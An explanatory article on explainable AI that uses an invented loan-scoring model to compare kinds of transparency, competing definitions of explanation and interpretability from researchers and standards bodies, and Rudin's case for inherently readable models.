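# Explainable AI: making a system's decision logic, or a summary of it, available

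## What a system's decision logic is

Explainable artificial intelligence, usually shortened to explainable AI or XAI, is the idea that people should be able to learn how an AI system reaches its decisions, whether they build, use or oversee the system or are affected by its decisions. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017), a law review article by computer scientists and lawyers, lists some of the decisions that computers have taken over, such as approving loans and credit cards, choosing taxpayers for audit, and granting or denying visas. Someone who is refused a loan or a visa may well want to know why. Explainable AI is also the name of the branch of computer science that develops methods for explaining such decisions, and authors in the field define it in competing ways.

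A system's decision logic is everything that determines how the system turns an input into a decision, including its rules or learned function, its thresholds and any steps that people carry out. The term can refer to a policy document, a program, a file of numbers or the record of one case, and a person who has one of these may still lack the others.

### Written rules and learned rules

A small invented loan model makes the parts visible. A bank asks each applicant for income and debt, both in thousands of euros, and for the number of missed payments. It then computes

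score = 0.5 × income − debt − 4 × missed payments

and takes off a further 6 if the applicant has at least one missed payment and a debt above 10. The bank approves the loan if the score is 0 or more. Take an applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one missed payment. Half the income gives 20, and subtracting 12 for the debt and 4 for the missed payment leaves 4. Both conditions for the further deduction hold, so the score drops to −2 and the bank refuses.

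A programmer could write this model by hand in a few lines. Someone at the bank would have picked the 0.5 and the limit of 10, presumably with reasons for each choice, and the computer would do the multiplication, check the two conditions and compare the result with 0. Anyone who can read the program could find the line that led to the applicant's rejection.

The bank could also arrive at the same model without anyone choosing the numbers. It would collect records of past loans, each listing the borrower's income, debt, missed payments and whether they repaid or defaulted. A programmer would write a formula with the numbers left blank and a program to fill them in. The program starts with arbitrary values, predicts the outcome of each past loan, measures how far off the predictions are, and adjusts each value slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many times, until the values stop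 changing much. The final values are the model's weights, which in this example are 0.5 for income, −1 for debt, −4 for each missed payment and −6 for the combination of a missed payment with high debt. This process is called training, and the measure of error it reduces is called the training objective.

A trained model with four weights is as easy to read as a hand-written one, but a large language model has billions of weights, and the structure of a neural network adds to the difficulty. The network consists of many small units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up, and passes a result to other units. Three units could represent the loan model's extra deduction: one that switches on for a missed payment, one that switches on for a debt above 10, and one that switches on only when the first two are both on. But training doesn't have to produce such a simple arrangement,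 and may spread the same effect over hundreds of units that also take part in other calculations.

The makers of a neural network have access to every number in it. In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020), the philosopher of science Kathleen Creel points out that someone with the weights and an input image could trace the responses of thousands of artificial neurons through a smaller network and predict how it will classify the image. They would still not know why the network succeeded or how much each neuron contributed. Following the sociologist Jenna Burrell, Creel attributes this to a mismatch between optimisation over a very large number of dimensions and human reasoning, which uses a few meaningful concepts at a time.

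In one of Creel's cases, Google researchers studied their own network from the outside to learn what it responded to when it recognised objects in photographs. They started with an image of random noise and altered it step by step so that the network classified it more strongly as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures showed dumbbells with forearms attached, an association the researchers could not have discovered from the network's record of correct answers. They guessed that the training photographs had seldom shown a dumbbell without someone lifting it.

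A black-box model is one whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings its recipients cannot follow. The same model can be a black box to one person and not to another. If a bank keeps its four-weight formula secret, the formula is a black box to the applicant but not to the bank, and publishing it would remove the secrecy. Even skilled people with full access to a large network cannot follow its workings, and most technical work on explanation addresses this second kind of opacity.

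### What the phrase can refer to

A system's "logic" can refer to at least six different things. The table lists them for the trained version of the loan model.

| What someone might disclose | In the loan example | What it shows | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy and thresholds | Lend to people likely to repay; approve at 0 or more | The aim, and where the bank draws the line | How a score comes about |
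| Source code | The program that reads the form, applies the model and compares the score with 0 | The order of the steps and any hand-written conditions | The learned numbers, when they sit in a separate file |
| Trained weights | 0.5, −1, −4 and −6 | The exact calculation | Why the numbers have these values and, in a large model, any rule a person could read |
| Input-output function | Which of all possible applicants would pass | Every decision the model would make | The steps in between |
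| Run on one case | 40, 12 and 1 give −2, a refusal | What happened to this applicant | What would happen to others |
| Training data and objective | Past loan records and the measure of error | Where the weights came from | The rule that resulted |

If the bank lowered the threshold from 0 to −3, the applicant would get the loan without any change to the model's weights. A manager set that threshold, so someone who studied only the model would miss the decision that settled the case.

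The input-output function is in principle the most complete item in the table, but observers see its outputs only for the inputs they try. A tester who tried a thousand applicants with debts of 10 or less would find that the one-line formula predicted every result, and would never discover the further deduction of 6. Kroll and colleagues treat this as a basic limit of computer science. They argue that testing a finished program, however extensively, gives an incomplete picture, and that observers can be certain of a property only if the designers built the system to guarantee it.

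### Functional, structural and run transparency

Creel divides knowledge about a computer system into three kinds. She had scientific computing in mind, but the division also applies to loan decisions.

Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that lead from input to output. For the loan model, these rules are the formula, the extra deduction and the threshold. Both machine learning and ordinary programming can destroy this kind of transparency. For example, modellers build up climate models over the years by joining sub-models for ocean, ice and cloud. Along the way they add "kludges", local fixes made only to get the whole model to run, not for any theoretical reason. The code may then no longer quite follow the algorithm as described on paper.

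Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements the algorithm. The same formula can be coded in many ways, some of which will contain mistakes. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, computed the same model with two standard software packages, compared the results, and found coding errors that their field had not noticed. In the loan program, if one form recorded income in euros and the code expected thousands of euros, the applicant's income would add 20,000 points to the score instead of 20, and the bank would approve the loan even though the published formula was correct.

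Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, on particular hardware with particular data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of balloon-borne telescopes, and reading the algorithm or the code won't reveal that. In Creel's other example, risk scores in criminal justice often use the number of prior arrests, and where police arrest one racial group more readily for the same conduct, the bias enters with the data. Suppose the loan applicant's missed payment was a clerical error. With no missed payments the score is 20 − 12 = 8, an approval, so the refusal is wrong even though the formula and the code are sound.

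Her central claim is that none of the three guarantees another. For example, the mathematicians Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem with a computer program. *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), which applies Creel's scheme to mathematics, classes that program as fully transparent in its algorithm and its code, although the proof it produced is too long for anyone to survey. With a neural network, by contrast, an engineer can follow every step of a run and still not know the rule.

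Knowing a rule does not show that it was applied. Someone audited by the tax office may wonder whether the published criteria or an official selected her. Kroll and colleagues argue that even a program's logs are weak evidence unless an observer also has the source code, the input data and the full operating environment, because all of these are needed to confirm that the logs reflect what the system did. They propose building systems that can prove, for each decision, that the announced rules produced it, which is possible without publishing everything.

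### Why training code does not contain the rule

Creel notes that a machine learning system involves two algorithms, one that guides the learning and one that results from it. People who call for an "open algorithm" do not always make clear which they want. In the loan example, the training program contains instructions for measuring error and adjusting weights, but the number 0.5 appears nowhere in it. A second bank could run the same program on its own records and get a model that ignores missed payments. Kroll and colleagues write that such source code exposes only the learning method "and not the data-driven decision rule".

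An earlier release of the code behind the "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, lacked key parameters, model weights and the data, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, by New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics (CSMaP). A documentation file was more informative than the code because it gave the relative value of each kind of reaction in the ranking. A like counted as half a retweet, a reply as 27 retweets, and a reply that the post's author answered as 75.

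In January 2026 X published a new version of its algorithm, which PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported as the complete source code. According to the company's documentation, its engineers had replaced every hand-engineered feature with a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from a media research institute in Hamburg, reported that the training data and the final model were missing, and apparently also the weightings that decide how prominently a post appears. Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the institute, recalled that earlier versions had openly contained preferences for posts by the owner, Elon Musk. He argued that any such preference in the new system would be in the trained model, which had learned from likes, replies and reposts what holds attention. The released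 files cannot confirm or refute his view of which content benefits. Readers could therefore learn less about X's preferences than before, even though X had published more of its program, because those preferences had moved from the code into the trained model's weights.

### Decisions made by chains of components

The loan model described so far takes in three numbers and produces a decision by itself, but few real systems work that way. *Decision Provenance* (2018), a paper on data flows and accountability, uses the term "decision pipelines" for chains of inputs, decisions and knock-on effects that run through several connected systems. The loan model's formula would describe only one step in such a pipeline. For example, a bank might buy the count of missed payments from a credit bureau, have a language model read the income off a payslip, pass both to the loan model, and let a clerk reconsider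 anyone who narrowly fails.

The links often belong to different organisations. In European law, the provider develops an AI system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. The affected person is the applicant, or anyone else the system helps to make a decision about.

*Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) maps a commercial AI recruitment tool that a municipality was considering, along with the municipality's existing hiring process, before the two were connected. The tool filters out candidates who lack mandatory qualifications and interviews the rest by chat. Hand-written rules score some answers and language models score others. For a minority of candidates, human evaluators at the provider score competence instead. The tool then combines the scores and ranks the candidates. At the municipality, recruiters and a hiring manager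 score applications and meet to draw up a shortlist. They then send candidates to an outside firm for personality tests, hold interviews and check references before the hiring manager chooses.

The list that reaches the recruiter doesn't show whether software or a person scored a given candidate. Human evaluators consider earlier answers when they judge later ones, while the software scores each answer independently. Two candidates with the same total may therefore have been assessed differently, in which case a recruiter who explains both scores in the same way will be wrong about one of them. The human steps were no easier to inspect, because assessors scored on a four-point scale with no structured requirement to document their reasons, and nobody formally recorded why the meeting chose its shortlist.

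Brännström and colleagues then compared three ways of connecting the tool to the process. In the lightest, the tool only collects applications and checks mandatory requirements, and people assess everyone who passes. In the second, its ranking replaces the recruiters' own first scores, so the shortlisting meeting starts from a list that nobody present drew up. In the third, there is no meeting: candidates above a cut-off go on to tests and interviews, and the rest are rejected without a human assessor seeing them. The software is identical in all three, but who rejects a candidate, and on what basis, differs. Even flawless documentation from the provider therefore cannot establish how candidates are rejected. The municipality's own records cannot either, since they do not cover what happens inside the tool.

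Other work suggests that this is normal in commercial AI. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) describes responsibility for AI systems as spread over many actors, and notes that researchers have documented relatively little about how those actors relate. With language models, organisations can also place standing instructions, called system prompts, ahead of a user's text. Every company between the model's developer and the final user can add its own, and *Position is Power* (2025) observes that each can see only what it added. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points to risks that arise when several suppliers' products interact, and that may stay hidden until the finished system is in use.

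Run transparency depends on keeping a record of each run from end to end, with the right information in it. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (2026) reports that developers of systems in which several language models work together use step-by-step traces to find where a run went wrong when something unexpected happens. *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (Jankov and Piernot, 2026) reports that companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs but omit the model version, the prompt, the thresholds and any later processing. Suppliers also update their models, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently by autumn. Without version records, nobody may be able to tell which configuration produced a disputed refusal.

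### Full disclosure and summary explanations

There are two broad ways to tell someone about decision logic. Full disclosure makes all of it available, as readable rules, source code or model weights. For the loan model, that would mean the formula, the further deduction, the threshold and any part that staff play, which would take only a few lines. For a large neural network, it would mean code and a very large file of weights, which would be just as complete but which no applicant could read.

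A summary explanation is a shorter account that leaves out part of the logic. The bank might tell the applicant, "We refused because you have missed a payment and your debt is above 10." This is accurate but leaves out income, so the applicant can't tell from it that someone with the same debt and missed payment but an income of 60 would score 8 and get the loan.

This summary is a local explanation because it concerns one decision. A global explanation describes the system's behaviour as a whole, such as "Income counts in your favour, debt and missed payments count against you, and a missed payment weighs more heavily when debt is above 10." This would help a regulator or a consumer group, but it does not tell the applicant which of these factors decided the outcome in their case. The full formula serves both purposes, because anyone can put one person's figures into it.

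The loan model is inherently interpretable, meaning that people can read and follow its logic without a second, explanatory model. Other models need a post hoc explanation, which a separate method computes after the model exists, typically by varying the inputs and observing the outputs. If the bank had bought its model as a sealed product, an analyst could submit altered copies of the application, note which changes turn the refusal into an approval, and report those changes as reasons. Other methods assign each input a share of the score. One widely used post hoc method fits a simple formula to a complex model's behaviour around one case. Creel cautions that although the formula may accurately describe the outputs near that case, the original model never computed it.

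Whether such an account is reliable depends on its fidelity, which is how closely it matches what the system does. Some authors call this faithfulness. Suppose the analyst reports that the bank takes half the income, subtracts the debt and subtracts 4 for each missed payment. This gives the right score for every applicant who has a clean record or a debt of 10 or less. For the applicant with an income of 40, a debt of 12 and one missed payment, it gives a score of 4, which means approval, but the bank refused her. She would find the explanation clear and reasonable, check the arithmetic, and conclude that the bank had made a mistake in her case.

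## How explainable AI has been defined

Some definitions of explainable AI require an explanation to be true, while others require only that somebody can understand it. An analyst's clear but mistaken account of why a loan was refused would count as an explanation only under the second kind. The builders of the first programs that explained their conclusions did not have to choose between these definitions, because the programs displayed the reasoning that had produced each conclusion.

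### From rule traces to separate explanations

Sheh and Monteath (2026), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, trace the idea back to expert systems, programs that draw conclusions from if-then rules written with specialists' help. MYCIN, which researchers at Stanford University built in the 1970s, used several hundred such rules to identify bacterial infections and recommend antibiotics. When MYCIN prompted a doctor for a test result, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. The doctor could also type HOW to see the rules behind a conclusion. An explanation was therefore an extract from the program's own reasoning, but it did not include the reasons for the rules. William Clancey, who built a teaching program on top of MYCIN, pointed to a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children. MYCIN could display this rule but had no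 record of the reason for it, which is that the drug stains growing teeth.

The phrase "explainable AI" is usually credited to a 2004 paper by Michael van Lent, William Fisher and Michael Mancuso on Full Spectrum Command, a training game for US Army infantry officers. In this game, an explanation was the answer a player got after an exercise by selecting a simulated soldier and asking what it had been doing and why. The game drew its answers from a log it kept during play.

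The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) announced its Explainable AI programme in 2016, when the most accurate models were neural networks, which had no written rules to show. DARPA wanted models that people could understand without much loss of accuracy, and explanations that would help users decide when to trust a system. It therefore described an explanation largely by its effect on the user. According to Sheh and Monteath, some groups in the programme inspected networks after training, while others trained a network to produce explanations. They caution that neither approach guarantees that the explanation and the decision come from the same operation of the network.

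By 2018, "explanation" usually meant an account separate from the system's own decision logic. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Cynthia Rudin writes that the word most often refers to a second model meant to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour, a use she calls misleading. Such a model can be wrong about the black box, whereas a MYCIN trace came from the rules that had produced the conclusion.

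### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Machine learning researchers more often used the term "interpretability". Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counted more than 20,000 publications on it in five years and found little agreement on what it was. They defined it as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", but said a formal definition of explanation "remains elusive". They argued that people need explanations when nobody can write down everything they want from a system. A bank, for example, can measure how well its model predicts defaults, but it cannot list every kind of unfairness it hopes to avoid, so someone has to examine the model's reasons. This only works if the explanation gives the real reasons, which the definition does not require.

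In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) declined to give a single definition because he considered interpretability "not a monolithic concept". He separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post hoc explanation, which may tell people something useful without showing how the model works. He then distinguished three kinds of transparency.

A model has simulatability if a person can work through every step of its calculation, using its inputs and parameters, in a reasonable time. The loan model passes easily. A linear formula with 5,000 inputs would not, so Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are interpretable by nature. A compact neural network could be easier to follow than a very deep tree. He adds that simulatability might refer either to the whole model or to a single prediction. For example, a person can follow one applicant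 through a decision tree that asks 20 yes-or-no questions along every path, but can't take in the whole tree, which has 2²⁰ (about a million) endpoints.

Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. In the loan model, −4 is the penalty for one missed payment. If the bank replaced debt with "factor 7", a number bought from a data broker that does not disclose what goes into it, a clerk could still do the arithmetic but could not explain that part of it. Lipton warns that the weight on even a familiar input can be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

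Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will settle on a unique solution, even on unseen data, but they have no such guarantee for modern deep networks. This kind of transparency does not make the finished model readable, since a formula with 5,000 inputs could have it too.

Lipton points out that people have none of the three forms of transparency. They explain their decisions after the fact, and may do so through a different process from the one that produced the decision. He takes this as a warning about post hoc methods. Admissions officers have attributed choices to "leadership" or "originality" when these explanations disguised racial or gender discrimination. Developers who tune explanations to satisfy an audience may, deliberately or not, produce equally plausible and misleading ones.

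### Definitions from standards bodies and governments

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) made the truth of an explanation a separate requirement. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) define an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". Their first principle, Explanation, requires the system to supply such evidence or reasons. Their second, Meaningful, requires that the intended recipients understand them.

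A false explanation can satisfy the first two principles. Suppose the bank tells the refused applicant, "You have lived at your current address for less than two years." The bank has given a reason and she understands it, but the model has no input for addresses. Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that the first two principles do not require a correct account, and write that the third, Explanation Accuracy, "imposes veracity". The bank's explanation fails this third principle, which requires that an explanation "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or accurately reflects the system's process.

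The accuracy of an explanation is separate from the accuracy of the decision. If the applicant's missed payment was a clerical error, the bank could accurately explain how it reached the wrong result. The fourth principle, Knowledge Limits, is that a system should operate only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output. For example, a program for identifying birds should not name a species when given a picture of an apple.

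Phillips and colleagues allow a true explanation to be incomplete. They give the example of a neuroscientist who describes a finding in technical detail to a colleague, simplifies it for an undergraduate and explains it differently again to friends and parents. By this standard, the bank's one-sentence summary can leave out income. The analyst's formula is harder to judge because it is an acceptable simplification for most applicants but wrong for the one who asked. The principle allows different measures of accuracy, which researchers were still developing in 2021.

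The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, describes explainability in *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* as enabling people affected by an outcome "to understand how it was arrived at", so that they can challenge it. Organisations may offer "the main factors in a decision", the data or logic behind it, or the reason why a similar-looking case turned out differently. A summary is therefore enough, and transparency does not generally extend to source code or proprietary datasets. Organisations should provide information on factors and logic "where feasible and useful", and the OECD notes that requiring explanations may reduce accuracy and place a heavy burden on small firms.

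ISO/IEC 22989, a general AI vocabulary published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission, treats explainability as a system's capacity to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand (ISO/IEC, 2022). ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification on explainability published in September 2025, defines it as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour" (ISO/IEC, 2025). A formula that its readers can follow unaided would meet this second definition, even if the system produces no account of itself.

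TS 6254 allows two kinds of reason. A rationale identifies causes that affected the decision. A justification is information "sufficient to choose a given decision", whether or not the system used it. For the refused applicant, the rationale would be that the deduction for a missed payment combined with high debt took her score below 0. A justification might be that an industry guideline advises against lending to people in her position, even though the model did not use the guideline. Either becomes an explanation once somebody expresses it understandably. ISO/IEC also accepts that an explanation for end users can "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. An applicant who did not know which kind of reason she had received could mistake a justification for the cause of the decision.

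The following table compares the definitions. Where a definition is silent, the entry gives what its wording or its authors' use of it suggests.

| Definition | What is explained? | Does a summary suffice? | Who must understand it? | Must it be true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | The model, its parts or its training; with post hoc methods, often one output | Not for simulatability, which covers the whole model; yes for post hoc explanation | A person with limited time | Transparency shows the real mechanism; post hoc explanations can mislead |
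| Doshi-Velez and Kim | General patterns or one decision | Depends on the task | "A human" | Not stated, but checking a system's reasoning requires it |
| Phillips and colleagues (NIST) | Output or process | Yes, with detail suited to the audience | The intended recipients | Yes, under the third principle |
| OECD | An outcome and how it came about | Yes, the main factors may be enough | People affected by the outcome | Not stated, but they must be able to challenge the outcome |
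| ISO/IEC 22989 | Results | Yes, the important factors | People in general | Implied, since the factors must have influenced the result |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | A decision or the system's wider behaviour | Yes, depending on the recipient's aims | "A given human audience" | A rationale must name real causes; a justification need not |

Most of these definitions accept a summary of the system's decision logic, and they differ more over whether that summary must be accurate. Disclosing the full logic comes closest to simulatability, but only if the model is small enough for readers to work through.

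### Language, audience and purpose

Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025), in *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, define an explanation of a model as a representation of the model in a language, for an audience and for a purpose. They call a model explainable if at least one such representation is accurate, uses a language its audience understands, and achieves its purpose.

The loan formula is a representation in algebra, which would suit an auditor who wants to recalculate past decisions. For the applicant, the bank could use plain English, as in its one-sentence summary about the missed payment and the debt above 10. Whether that sentence is a good explanation depends on what she wants it for. It is useful if she wants to know what to change, because paying her debt down to 10 would avoid the further deduction and give her a score of 20 − 10 − 4 = 6, an approval. She couldn't use it to check the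 bank's arithmetic, because it contains no weights and no threshold.

Merry and colleagues also ask how anyone would know that a representation is accurate. They divide an explanation into a hypothesis about what part of a model does and the evidence for that hypothesis. The two can suit people with different levels of expertise. A patient can understand that beta-blockers reduce performance anxiety by slowing a racing heart, while a pharmacologist examines the clinical trials. In the loan example, the applicant could read the sentence about her debt and a regulator could check it against the formula. On this view, a list of how much each input mattered may be evidence for a hypothesis, but it is not an explanation by itself because it includes no hypothesis about what the model does with those inputs.

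They distinguish "explainable" from "explained" because a model may allow a complete explanation that nobody has yet worked out. A fully explained model may also be a bad one. If the bank had trained on faulty records, an auditor could correctly explain every step of the resulting formula, but the formula would still predict defaults badly. The paper then proposes a formal test for models that people can explain in full.

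### Conflicting uses of the terms

Specialists do not agree on which word to use. ISO/IEC chose "explainability" as its umbrella term and noted that some circles call the same thing interpretability. It treats transparency as a different property, which requires that appropriate information about a system reaches the relevant people. Its 2022 vocabulary required only that this information be "made available", but TS 6254 changed the wording to "communicated". A bank that filed its formula in an archive unknown to applicants could meet the old wording more easily than the new.

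*Explainable AI* (2019), a policy briefing from the Royal Society, the British academy of sciences, lists five terms for what people want from AI: interpretable, explainable, transparent, justifiable and contestable. It describes their use as inconsistent but identifies a shared idea, that someone can present the system in a way "understandable to a particular audience for a particular purpose".

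*Causal Interpretability for Machine Learning* (2020) collects several definitions of interpretability. One is how well a person can understand the cause of a decision, and another is how consistently a person can predict the model's decisions. A person may be able to do one without the other. The bank's summary tells the applicant the cause of the refusal, but she cannot use it to predict the result for a neighbour. A clerk who has watched thousands of decisions might predict well without having seen the formula.

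Definitions remained unsettled in papers from 2026. In *GFGE*, Zhong (2026) finds three positions on how interpretability relates to explainability. Some authors regard interpretability as a precondition for explainability, others hold that every explainable model is interpretable but not the reverse, and a third group uses the words interchangeably. Zhong himself defines interpretability as the degree to which an observer can make sense of something, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account of it.

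*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI for diagnosing disease from tissue samples, defines seven terms for that field alone. It calls a model interpretable if a pathologist can understand its reasoning from its structure or native outputs, and explainable if faithful evidence accompanies its output. Under these definitions, a large neural network with a reliable post hoc method could meet a hospital contract that required an "explainable" model. It would fail if the hospital's lawyers thought an explainable model must also be interpretable, because nobody can follow how the network itself works.

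Authors have changed Lipton's terms as they adopted them. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used survey, turned his three kinds of transparency into nested levels, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. Under Lipton's definitions, the loan formula with "factor 7" would be a counterexample. According to *NEWRON* (2021), the survey also treats interpretability as a passive feature of a model and explainability as an active one, covering whatever anyone does to clarify how the model works.

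*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) follows Lipton's framework but describes algorithmic transparency as a fully open mathematical process from input to output. A deep network with published weights would meet that description, but Lipton uses deep networks as his example of models that lack algorithmic transparency. Innani and colleagues cite Lipton when describing transparency as a matter of documentation and governance, but he wrote about understanding a model's mechanism.

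Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025), in *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education*, warned that inconsistent terms cause misunderstandings. In footnotes added after publication, they acknowledge two errors of their own, which they attribute to oversight. They had presented Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability as a definition of explainability, and they had credited Lipton with a scheme that placed interpretability under explainability. In Lipton's scheme, interpretability is the overarching term, and transparency and post hoc explanation come under it.

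### One definition or several

The main argument for a single definition is that it would let people check whether a system is explainable. Merry and colleagues argue that a rule requiring explainability has a weak basis if experts can only recognise explainability when they see it, because an auditor cannot test for that. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that research also needs a common measure. Without one, nobody can compare a model that uses few inputs with one that reasons from a few typical examples, although researchers call both simple. They observe that work on fairness and privacy flourished once those fields had formal criteria.

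People want explanations for different reasons. Doshi-Velez and Kim expect needs to vary with the time available, the user's expertise and whether the question concerns one case or a general pattern. A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, while someone investigating discrimination may spend hours on it. Doshi-Velez and Kim propose to find the important differences by testing many methods on many real tasks and looking for tasks on which the same methods succeed. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) draws on philosophy and the social sciences to argue that answers to "why" questions should be contrastive, selective and interactive. A loan applicant, for example, wants to know why the bank refused her instead of approving her, and she may have a follow-up question.

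Sheh and Monteath let the purpose of an explanation determine whether it must be true. When a user asks a service robot why it did something surprising, they think a plausible answer that the user will accept may be better than the true one, as long as it fits the robot's behaviour in situations people are likely to observe. For accident investigations and legal compliance, they require the real reason. They concede that an end user may be unable to tell a true account from a rationalisation. This weakens the case for letting truth vary with purpose, at least in decisions such as lending, where an applicant given a merely plausible reason has no way of knowing that the bank applied the looser standard.

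Lipton's later paper *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017) blames both supporters and critics of interpretable machine learning for failing to commit to specific definitions, and urges the field to move past the word. He had earlier advised that any claim about interpretability should state which sense it uses. Merry and colleagues show that a shared definition is compatible with this advice, since theirs has fixed requirements, including accuracy, but leaves the audience, language and purpose to be specified. It does not determine who specifies them. Under the same definition, a bank that wants applicants to know how to improve their chances could judge its one-sentence explanation a success, while an applicant who wants to contest the refusal could judge it a failure.

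## Making the full decision logic readable

An applicant contesting a refusal can do more with the bank's whole formula than with one sentence about it, as long as she can read the formula. To make a system's full logic readable, developers can choose a kind of model that people can read, or they can train a neural network and then work out what it computes from its internal parts. Readable models have a long history and suit decisions that rest on a modest number of meaningful inputs. Research on reading trained networks is newer, and its most complete accounts cover simple tasks in small networks.

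### Rule lists, scoring systems and additive models

A rule list is a series of if-then statements that a reader goes through from the top until one applies. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin gives an example that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Broward County, Florida. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

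- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

This list predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with a clean record but not for a 30-year-old with three prior offences. Many people would object to that, and they can because the rules are visible.

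CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by reducing the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take far too long, so the algorithm uses mathematical results to exclude large groups of lists at once. It found the best one for the Florida data in under a minute.

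A scoring system adds up whole-number points. Criminologists and doctors have built them by hand for about a century, and algorithms can now learn them from data. Rudin shows one with five items that predicts arrest within three years of release from prison. A person gets one point for having two or more prior arrests and another for being 18 to 24 at release, and loses a point for being 40 or older. A total of 1 corresponds to a risk of 50%, and a total of 2 to 73.1%. Each further point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7. A judge can add up the points without a computer, but finding the best system is much harder with small whole numbers than with weights that can take any value.

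An additive model gives each input its own function and adds the results:

f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_d(x_d)

Here x₁ to x_d are the d inputs, and f₁ to f_d turn each one into a contribution to the score. In the loan example, f₁ would be half the income, f₂ would be minus the debt, and f₃ would be −4 for each missed payment. The functions can also be curved. For debt, the bank could use a curve that falls gently up to 10 and steeply after that. If the bank printed the three functions as charts, the applicant could read off her three contributions and add them.

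This form cannot represent the loan model's further deduction of 6, which depends on debt and missed payments together. Without that deduction, the refused applicant would get the loan. Developers can add a function of both inputs, f₂₃(debt, missed payments), which a reader can inspect as a small grid. The number of possible pairs grows from 3 with three inputs to 4,950 with 100, and a model that includes many of them soon becomes unreadable.

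### Rudin's argument and its limits

Rudin argues that people making high-stakes decisions, such as those about parole or medical treatment, should use models like these instead of black boxes with explanations attached. If a separate explanation matched the black box in every case, it could replace the black box. One that matches in only 90% of cases, for example, misleads one person in ten, and the people who receive it can't tell whether they are among those misled.

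Rudin argues that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones on structured data, meaning tables whose columns stand for something recognisable. This counters the usual defence of black boxes, that they predict better. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed dataset varied by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

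She also gives a reason to expect accurate, readable models in many fields. When data is limited, many different models usually have nearly the same accuracy. She calls these models the Rashomon set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model, though she does not claim that it must or that finding one will be easy.

Complexity also leads people to make mistakes when they use a model. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. If staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current offence, which judges are meant to take into account themselves. A judge would see this omission in a three-rule list, but Rudin suspects that many judges who use COMPAS do not know about it.

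Two comparisons from that period support her claim about accuracy. On the Florida data, the three-rule list and COMPAS had similar rates of correct and false predictions. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO asked competition entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues entered an additive model instead, which performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize.

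The COMPAS comparison is weaker evidence than it appears, because the rule list matched a secret model rather than a complex learned one. By Rudin's account, experts designed COMPAS by hand, and people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. The FICO result is more relevant, but it comes from one dataset, and neither comparison includes black-box models built since 2018.

Comparisons of language models show that more readable ones need much more computing or many more neurons to perform as well as ordinary ones. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, estimate that their more readable models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar capability. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, needed eight times as many neurons per layer to match an ordinary model's prediction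 error. Rudin's claim about structured data can still be true, because lending based on income and debt is a different problem from predicting the next word of a text.

Rudin's argument that explanations must be wrong also has a gap, because it applies only to explanations that imitate the whole black box. A summary can leave things out and still be true, like the bank's one-sentence explanation. Rudin separately objects that such summaries may omit too much to be useful.

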